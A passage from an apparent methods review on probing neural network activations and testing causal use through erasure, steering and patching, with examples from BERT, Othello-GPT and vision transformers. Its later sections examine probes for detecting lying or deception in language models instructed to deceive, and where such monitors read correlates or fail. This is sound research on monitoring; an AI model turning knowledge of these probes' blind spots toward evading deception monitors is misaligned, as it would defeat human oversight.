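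Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing information about them does not harm the model's performance. This one counterexample is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the decoded property.

### When the word is hidden

BERT is trained to predict hidden words, so the experiment with visible words tests it in an unusual situation. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each word replaced by a mask, which lowered the accuracy before erasure to about 57%.

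Coarse part of speech still mattered, since erasing it reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while random removal reduced it to 54.55%. Phrase ends no longer looked harmful, since erasing them now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points instead of raising it by 0.3. For dependency labels, INLP's count of removed directions was 820, more than the 768 that exist. Accuracy was exactly 4.67% after either erasure or random removal, presumably because nothing remained in the activations and BERT predicted the same word everywhere.

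The masked experiment also gives more detail on which words suffered when coarse part of speech was removed:

| Hidden word | Before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01% | 72.94% | 4.28% |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 83.53% | 16.64% |
| Verb | 46.72% | 44.85% | 34.99% |
| Noun | 42.91% | 38.94% | 34.26% |

After the erasure, BERT made the kind of errors one would expect from a model without part-of-speech information. In the sentences the researchers inspected, it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. These errors are more convincing evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information than the fall in accuracy is, because general damage to the activations would not obviously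 produce them.

### Information left behind and information lost

Erasure can mislead in two ways. If it leaves some of the property in the activations, the model may seem not to use something it still has. If it damages other information, the model may seem to depend on a property it doesn't need.

INLP leaves much of the information in place because it removes only what linear probes can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word vectors, which cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They also point out that information erased across a whole dataset may still be readable within part of it. For example, a probe might be unable to predict gender across a set of biographies but still be able to predict it among the nurses.

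Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure both problems. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject and were supposed to leave the number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged. To score each edit, they trained separate validation probes for the two properties on data in which neither predicts the other.

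Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to what a perfect edit would produce. For erasure of a property with k values, that ideal is an equal probability for every value:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(output after erasure, equal probabilities)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the erasure, TV is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

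Specificity, which Canby and colleagues call selectivity, compares the other probe's output before and after:

specificity = 1 − TV(output after, output before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from the original output. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, TV is 0.2, m is 0.8 and specificity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing gets no credit for its perfect specificity.

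At BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

| Method | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases) | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE (erases) | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |
| AlterRep (replaces) | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal prevents even the best linear probe from decoding the property. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes each activation towards the opposite value of the property, such as plural instead of singular. Methods that replace the value were more complete than the two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE, at every layer.

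However, the erasers' low completeness doesn't prove that the subject's number was still there. Completeness depends on how confident the validation probe is, not on whether it is right. Suppose that after erasure the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for a random half of the sentences and 0.1 for the rest. Its output then contains no information about the subject, but completeness is only 0.2.

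Canby and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their validation probes were not trained on erased activations, and every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes may behave unpredictably when number is erased. They regard this as a flaw in erasure. It could affect BERT too, since its later layers were not trained on such activations either. But testing whether information about number survived erasure would require refitting the validation probes on the erased activations.

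### Erasing with fewer directions

INLP needs many rounds because a probe's weights usually don't point along the difference between the class averages. In the two-dimensional example, that difference is (2, 1.5) − (1, 0.5) = (1, 1), but the first round removed the direction (1, 2). Removing (1, 1) instead moves both averages to (0.25, −0.25) in one step.

This method is called mean projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single mean projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and changed the similarities between other words less.

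Sahoo and colleagues' regression showed that a linear probe can't beat a constant output when all classes have the same average representation. *LEACE* (2023) proves this for every convex loss, including cross-entropy. It also proves the converse, that if no linear probe can beat a constant output, the averages must be equal.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

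h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] · δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Like mean projection, it moves each activation only along δ. The inverse covariance matrix adjusts how far, to allow for correlations between dimensions.

The guarantee covers linear probes with convex losses, but it does not extend to checking an erasure with AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when its average is the same for both classes. For example, suppose every positive example scores 0, three-quarters of the negatives score −1, and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but AUROC is 0.75.

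In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. With visible words, word accuracy was 94.12% before erasure. These are the accuracies after erasure, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
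|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class, or 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Refitted probes then scored below the majority baseline for coarse part of speech and about 3 points above it for the other two properties. Removing the same number of random directions hardly affected word prediction, so the remaining losses are much easier to attribute to the property. Adding the true labels brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties.

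In this rerun, INLP did less damage than random removal for dependency labels and fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reasonably conclude that the INLP results for these properties can't show a causal link. But INLP had used 779 projections for dependency labels and 765 for fine part of speech, on activations with 768 dimensions. The 4.67% after random removal matches what Elazar and colleagues got when apparently nothing was left. The comparison therefore reflects running out of dimensions more than whether BERT uses dependency labels.

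The more precise methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but they greatly reduce the size of the effect. Erasing coarse part of speech caused a loss of 32 points in the original study, 21 in the INLP rerun, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Erasing dependency labels caused the largest loss in the original study, but with LEACE the loss was 7 points, compared with 23 for fine part of speech. A report should therefore name the erasure method next to the effect and shouldn't present the number of points lost as a measure of the property's importance.

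Some of the difference may also arise because INLP removed information about the property that the other methods left in nonlinear form. The smaller effects are better controlled, but they aren't necessarily closer to the full effect of losing the property.

### If erasure has no effect

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that if a model keeps its accuracy when a property is suppressed, it doesn't need that property, whereas a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Unchanged accuracy would therefore be more informative than a drop, but only if the suppression is complete. Their own attempts to suppress properties by adversarial training were not fully successful.

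A null result also applies only to what happens after the edited layer. The null result from erasing information about phrase starts at BERT's last layer shows that the word-prediction step doesn't depend on that information in a linear form. Earlier layers may already have used it. In the masked experiment, erasing it at layers 5 and 7 slightly lowered word accuracy.

If a property is erased at an earlier layer, later layers may restore it. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer, let the model continue, and trained new probes on later layers. With visible words, erasing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for the upper layers. With masked words, however, later probes scored only 33% to 42% after erasure at layer 2, close to the majority baseline of 32%.

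A layer could restore a property by converting information that the erasure left in nonlinear form, or by recomputing it from other properties of the word and its context. Attention could also have brought back some information from BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of the text, because Elazar and colleagues left them unedited.

The erased direction may also not be the one the model uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that a probe's boundary between classes may not match how the model encodes the property. Their warning is about edits that replace a value, but it also applies to INLP. LEACE is less exposed to this problem because it makes the class averages equal, which prevents every linear readout, not just one probe, from recovering the property.

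*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn so that later layers can't restore the property in linear form. Each layer's edit is fitted to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. Editing every layer creates more opportunities for damage, so the random control should also run at every layer. Multilayer probes refitted after each edit can check for nonlinear traces. If these probes also fail to recover the property and the model's accuracy stays the same, it is much harder to argue that the model was using the property.

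## Changing the decoded information to test its effect

Erasure tests whether a model does worse without certain information. A more specific test is to change the information, for example from "true" to "false", and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers mainly do this by steering or by activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input.

### Steering

If h is an activation, v is the chosen vector and α is a number that sets the dose, the steered activation is

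h′ = h + αv

Common choices for v are a probe's weights and the difference between the average activations of two classes. The experimenter makes this change at one or more layers, runs the rest of the model from h′, and compares the output with what the model produces without the change.

The two-dimensional tense probe from earlier had weights w = (1, 2) and constant b = −3, and it gave the sentence at (1, 0.5) a score of −1, which means "present". Adding 0.4 · (1, 2) moves the sentence to (1.4, 1.3) and raises its score to 1, which means "past". The score would change this way whatever the model does with tense, because adding αv always changes a linear score by α(w·v). The new score is therefore no evidence that the model uses tense. That evidence has to come from the model's output, such as a continuation of the sentence that is now in the past tense.

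A vector that separates two classes widely doesn't necessarily steer a model well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared separation with steering across 50 behaviours. The distance between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variance in how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (p = 0.756). With 50 data points, the test could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

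### Activation patching

Patching takes the new activation from a real input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the answer is "Paris", and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.

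If the third run gives "Paris", the replaced activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that later layers use. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. If D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", then

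patching effect = (D patched − D Colosseum) / (D Eiffel − D Colosseum)

For example, if D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means patching did not change D, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

Replacing a whole activation changes everything it contains, not just the property that a probe decodes. To test only a probe's direction v, scaled to length 1, an experimenter can patch that component alone:

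h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) · v

A null result is also hard to interpret. An unchanged output may mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which is how *PatchLens* (2026) interprets it, or that the model has several copies of the information, so replacing one makes no difference. It therefore helps to patch several layers and positions, both separately and together.

### Controls

Any large enough change to the activations will alter some answers. In Sahoo and colleagues' steering test, random directions corrected nearly as many answers as the real one. A steering experiment should therefore include random vectors of the same length as v, added at the same layers and positions. For patching, a comparable control is an activation from an input that has the same value of the property but differs in other ways.

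Testing several multipliers is more informative than testing one, because if v represents the property, the output should shift further as the multiplier grows in size and shift the other way when its sign changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. The same study counts the examples that move in the wrong direction, because an average can hide them. If steering raises the logit difference by 2 for 80% of examples and lowers it by 3 for the other 20%, the average is still a gain of 1.

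Strong steering can also make a model's output worse. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and storm. Strong steering in the middle layers had the largest effect but made the text less coherent. The study therefore had another language model score coherence separately, and rejected settings with a low average coherence score.

Patching can also push a model into unusual states if the inputs are unusual. Some researchers create the second prompt by adding random noise to the word vectors for "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another building. In one test of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda found that the highest patching effect was two to five times as large with noise as with a different name. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping in similar words instead.

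Before running the test, the experimenter should predict how the output will change. If every changed answer counts as a success, the experimenter cannot tell whether the intervention changed the property or disrupted the model more generally.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known positive case is Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases.

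Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with 26.7% for the best linear probe on a network with random weights. Multilayer probes had an error as low as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on random weights. The multilayer probes were clearly decoding information that came from training, and it seemed to be in a nonlinear form.

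To test whether the model used the decoded board state, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the multilayer probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They edited every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers can otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so if the model uses the board state, its predictions should change to match the new legal moves. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's top N predictions and counted both missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors.

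Measured against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. General damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce the right legal moves for each altered board, so these results are strong evidence that the model uses the board information.

### Why the linear probes failed

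Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes work very well on the same model if the labels are different. Instead of asking whether a disc is black or white, they asked whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
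| Multilayer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Suppose the activations contain +v when a disc belongs to the current player and −v when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +v on Black's turns and −v on White's, and a white disc gives the reverse. Over a whole game these roughly cancel for each colour, so the two colours have nearly the same average activation and a linear probe can't separate them. A multilayer probe can determine the colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is.

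This also explains the 75%. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of the discs would be right on about three-quarters of all squares.

Nanda and colleagues' reported accuracy of 34% to 37% for probes on a network with random weights calls for caution, because always answering "empty" would score about 50% and Li and colleagues' linear probes reached over 70% on random weights. Li and colleagues' baseline is more credible.

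Nanda and colleagues also steered the model by adding the linear probe's directions at every layer. The average numbers of errors were:

| Edit to the board | No intervention | Multilayer probe, gradient descent | Linear probe, vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the owner of a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding one vector per layer thus worked at least as well as the more complicated procedure.

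Even here, the decoded board doesn't fully explain the model's moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and did so more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Yet changing the decoded board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model may use several methods at once.

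*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concludes that all of them learn the board layout. Decoding the board from more models makes the result more general, but it doesn't replace the evidence from editing the board representation.

The colour probes' 75% accuracy shows only how well that kind of probe could predict those labels. A researcher who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks the board. When a probe does badly, the network may not represent the property, or it may represent it in different terms from the labels or in a form the probe can't extract. The probe may also have had too few training examples.

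### Counting objects in images

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It adds one more token, CLS, whose final activation determines the classification. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count simple black shapes, from 1 to 10 per image. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

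They made pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and another with only A. They then copied activations between the two images in both directions, and separately trained linear probes to predict the count:

| Layers | Object tokens: probe | Object tokens: patching | CLS: probe | CLS: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Changes the count if it adds or removes an object | Low accuracy | No change in the answer |
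| Middle | Rising, but still imprecise | Changes the count even if the object is in both images | Rises above 90% | No change in the answer |
| Final | Above 90% | No change in the answer | High accuracy | Changes the count |

Copying the middle-layer activation of object A's tokens from the two-object image to the one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both images. The activation evidently contained some information about the rest of the image, although the probe could recover little of the count from it.

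In the final layers, probes could read the count from object tokens, but replacing those tokens had no effect. After the last layer, replacing them can't have an effect, because the classifier uses only CLS. In an example with four objects, however, the effect had disappeared by layer 9 (counting from 0), when attention could still have moved information to CLS. Huang and Chang suggest that the answer is already fixed in CLS by then. In the middle layers, CLS may still be receiving new information from the object tokens, which would explain why the effect of replacing CLS there doesn't last. They call this explanation preliminary.

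The evidence that middle-layer object tokens are only weakly decodable is also limited. With 100 images per count and a 75–25 split, the probe had only 750 training examples for ten classes in 768 dimensions. It also had to predict the exact count, but the tokens may contain only a rough count. Huang and Chang's patching results support this possibility. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, patching the shared object's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. A probe for "more or fewer than two objects" might have been more accurate.

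The null results in the final layers don't rule out redundancy either, because background tokens also contained the count in those layers. Huang and Chang checked only 20 image pairs on one model, so the pattern is worth testing elsewhere but hasn't yet been shown to hold for vision transformers in general.

### A perfect probe at every layer

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on images use what they learned from the images when answering questions in text. One of their models was Chameleon-7B, which represents words and pieces of images as tokens in a shared vocabulary. They subtracted the average starting vector of its image tokens from that of its text tokens, then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations.

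They tested 250 navigation questions, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and 250 questions about logical expressions. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points, from 42.0% to 14.4%, and raised logic accuracy by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, and removing it at any of layers 0 to 4 lowered it by at most 6. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had no clear effect.

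A linear probe on the full activations distinguished navigation questions from logic questions with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, including layer 5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this score to vocabulary, since one task uses words like "left" and the other uses words like "True". The scores therefore don't show that spatial information is equally decodable at every layer but used only near layer 5. Their later probes on navigation questions alone are more relevant. At layer 5, one of these probes predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the majority class.

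Zhang and colleagues also ran the random control missing from the BERT experiments, using 20 random removals rescaled to match the size of the real one. Across layers 0 to 7, the change in logic accuracy minus the change in navigation accuracy was 15.2 points for the real direction and averaged −1.9 points for the random ones. The effect depends on the direction, but its size varied between runs, with other runs of the same removal giving 32.0 and 20.0 points.

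The drop in accuracy doesn't look like a simple loss of spatial information. These are yes/no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right, yet accuracy fell to 14.4%. The model must have given many invalid answers or become systematically wrong. Reports of a result like this should include the share of valid answers.

Putting the removed direction back gave less convincing evidence. In a separate run, removing it at layer 5 lowered the navigation score by 13.2 points, and adding it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. Adding random directions instead recovered 6.8 points on average (standard deviation 6.8), so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the recovery depends on the direction. Steering the intact model with a constant vector didn't improve navigation at either strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the useful signal is how the component varies from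 token to token, which a constant vector can't supply.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, another model that handles images and text, removing the corresponding direction had a very strong effect on a spatial task. But a probe restricted to that direction distinguished navigation from logic questions with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's output and still poorly predict the label a researcher chose.

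### Features that the probe and the model share

A probe's direction usually combines many things, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

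Each vector dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is for the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so most of the fᵢ are 0 for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to something simpler than a whole activation does, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

Tiwari and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20. They gave the model true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction t_G from Bürger and colleagues, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

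Substituting the sum above into the probe's score gives

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + f_k(w·d_k)

They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w·dᵢ. The model ranking used the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False), which estimates how much a small change in fᵢ would affect the answer. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12, although chance would give fewer than one.

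They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the activations and let the model continue. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers. Removing features from only the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five repetitions with different samples, the averages were:

| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
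|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing 16 random features is a weak control because most features are inactive for any given statement. Removing the features most aligned with the probe is a better one. This took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but flipped only half as many answers. The gap was smaller on data held out from the ranking, with sets of 28 features, where removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

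Removing the full probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, more than any of the sets in the table, which is evidence that the model uses something the probe found, although the title suggests otherwise. The ranking in the top row of the table also uses the probe, but it accounts for how active each feature is as well as how well it aligns with the probe's direction. The failure is therefore specific to ranking features by alignment alone, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. A feature can align with the probe's direction and still have little effect if it is rarely active.

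### A push towards one answer

Even an intervention that has a larger effect than its random controls may only make the model more likely to say a particular word. After Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features, the model's answers flipped for 90 of 800 statements, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True".

Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. But 12.1% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4.4% of the "False" ones, so there is still a push towards "False". This push didn't make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

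Correct answers fell from 322 to 264 with 90 flips, so 74 flips made an answer wrong and 16 made one right. Only four flips were from "False" to "True", so at least 70 of the 86 changes from "True" to "False" must have been on true statements. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' explanation that the features provide evidence for "True", which the model loses when they are removed. But a general shift towards "False" could produce the same pattern if the model was less certain about true statements, which it had been told to deny.

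Their coherence check can't distinguish these explanations, because it counts any answer of "True" or "False" as coherent. A better test would ask half of the questions in reverse, as "Is this statement false?" An edit that changes the model's information about truth should then move the answers in the two halves towards opposite words, while an edit that only makes one word more likely would move both the same way. Jayabahu's steering with the secret bit had a similar ambiguity. The Othello edits largely avoid it, since each edit should lead to a different set of moves.

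### Effects the model doesn't produce itself

An intervention can also work through a route that the model never uses in normal running. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a small network, and a version with three hidden units shows the arithmetic. For an input x, let the units be

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 for every input. All the work is done by h₃.

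Suppose we now patch the component along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if v carried the information the network uses. A probe along v would also recover x perfectly. But the patch moved half of the variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, into h₂, which no real input activates.

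Completely replacing h₁ and h₂ reveals the problem, because the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Checking the size of the edit would not have revealed it, since the patch moved the activation by only half the distance between the two inputs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends repeating the patch without the part of v that cannot affect the output, and checking how much real examples vary along the rest. In the small network, only h₂ remains, and it never varies, so the second patch changes nothing.

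The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output increased it by 8%. This mismatch doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because the direction that the earlier study accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than whole-activation patching. Wu and colleagues have replied that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful. That may be true if the goal is only to control the output, but claiming that the model normally uses the decoded information requires evidence that ordinary inputs produce the same effect.

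## What may be claimed from which evidence

Probe scores, controls and interventions each support only some claims about a model. An intervention, for example, can have a striking effect on a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. *Case Study*, a web page that grades probing as a scientific method, finds that researchers often write "the model represents X" when their evidence shows only that a linear probe can decode X from one layer on one dataset.

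### Four claims and their evidence

The table lists four claims in order of strength. The numbers in the model sentences are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the label in named conditions | A held-out score for each condition, with an interval and a baseline | "A linear probe on layer 15 predicted the tense of the main verb with 90% accuracy in news text and 84% in dialogue, where guessing gives 50%." |
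| The trained network, not the probe, accounts for the score | A random-weight baseline, and a control task if the inputs recur | "In news text, the same kind of probe scored 61% on a copy of the network with random weights." |
| The probe reads the named property, not a correlate | Test data in which the property and its likely correlates conflict | "Accuracy was 88% on sentences in which time words such as 'yesterday' conflict with the tense of the verb." |
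| The model uses the property | An intervention that has the predicted effect on the output, with controls | "Reversing the component along the probe's direction changed the tense of the model's continuation in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for random directions." |

Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. Linear probes on BERT could decode whether a film review was positive, but they did not significantly beat probes on randomised networks, so the experiment doesn't show that training contributed to the score.

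Lu's direction was calculated from correctness labels, but when those labels conflicted with the model's own judgement, the direction tended to follow the model's judgement. An untrained network can't judge whether an answer is right, so this signal almost certainly came from training, but it wasn't a signal of correctness.

The probe that Jayabahu trained on both roles decoded the secret bit rather than the prescribed answer, but steering along its direction had little effect on the model's output.

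The other tests are still needed after an intervention succeeds. The intervention changes everything that the direction encodes, so it can't show which of two correlated properties produced the effect. A model can also use information that a probe fails to decode, as Huang and Chang's counting model seemed to do in its middle layers.

Researchers can't rule out every correlate, because they can only test the ones they have thought of. They should therefore name the ones they tested. For example, they should write "the probe doesn't depend on time words", which others can check, rather than "the probe detects tense itself", which readers may take to mean that the researchers ruled out everything else.

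### The invented lie detector in prose

The invented probe for instructed lying had four quite different scores. "The probe works" is true of its training templates and false of long role-play, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to monitor role-play. "The model knows it is lying" goes much further than the data. It implies that the probe reads lying and not the instruction or the topic, and that the model has some use for this information. The false alarms on honest texts that mention lying even count against it, since they suggest that the probe partly reads the topic. A better summary would be:

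> A linear probe for instructed lying was 97% accurate on its training templates, 82% on new wordings and 56% in long role-play, where guessing gives 50%. It raised false alarms on 62% of honest texts that mention lying. We did not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

If a report also gives a pooled score, it should show how much of that score comes from datasets used to train the probe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) calculates its metrics with and without the dataset that supplied the training examples for some of its probes.

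### Failed conditions and untested ones

The role-play result could read: "In long role-play, we could not distinguish the probe from guessing (56 of 100 correct, 95% interval 46% to 65%)." It would be wrong to write that the model doesn't represent lying in role-play, because a probe trained on role-play might find the information easily.

*Case Study*, by contrast, treats a probe's failure as evidence that the model does not represent the property. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, give a counterexample from neuroscience. Single-cell recordings show that certain areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but a classifier could not decode it from scans of those areas. Barez and colleagues likewise list "not encoded" as an inappropriate conclusion from low probe accuracy. They have the better argument, and even *Case Study* acknowledges that linear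 probes may miss nonlinear representations. The failure of linear colour probes on Othello-GPT is a clear example of a misleading result.

An untested condition needs its own sentence, such as "We did not test lies that the model told without an instruction." In a table, "not tested" is clearer than a dash, which could also mean that there were too few examples or that the measure doesn't apply. The probe's name should also match the conditions tested. Here, "probe for instructed lying" is better than "deception probe", which readers will expect to work on uninstructed lies too.

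The same distinction applies to claims about whether the model uses a direction. "We did not test whether the model uses this direction" is not evidence either way, whereas "Erasing this direction at layer 20 did not change the model's answers" is a result. To interpret that result, the reader needs to know how complete the erasure was.

### How one abstract describes its scores

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of *Caught in the Act* that linear probes can detect deception "with extremely high accuracy". They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and counted the arguments for wrong answers as deceptive. A logistic-regression probe classified each argument from the activations at its final token.

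The same abstract reports chance accuracy for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for larger models, and over 90% for their reasoning variants. "Extremely high" fits only the reasoning variants, and apparently only one of the two in the study, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The caption of the main figure gives 0.9 for the 7B model. The abstract also mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists six Qwen 2.5 models and no Llama models.

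The figures support the claim that the label is decodable in the larger models. What the trained networks contributed is less clear, because the main text describes no control task or random-weight baseline. The probe scored at chance on the smallest models, so it doesn't succeed on every network. However, each model wrote its own arguments, and the larger models' arguments may simply have been easier to classify. Running all six models on the same arguments would separate the effect of the network from the effect of the text.

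To check that the probes detect deception and not a correlate, Boxo and colleagues used INLP, the iterative erasure method. They report about 20 directions that predict the label in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B, but a correlate could be spread over just as many. In their data, every deceptive argument defends a wrong answer and every honest one defends a right answer, so a probe for "this conclusion is false" would score just as well as a probe for deception. Their other check, which attributes the probe's score to parts of the input, is a better way to look for correlates.

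They did not measure how removing the directions affects the model's output, so whether the models use them remains untested. They also acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception. A summary that fits the evidence would be:

> Linear probes could not distinguish arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones in 1.5B-parameter models. They were 70% to 80% accurate in larger models and about 90% accurate in one 7B reasoning model. The models wrote all the arguments when instructed to, and we did not test whether the models use the directions the probes found.

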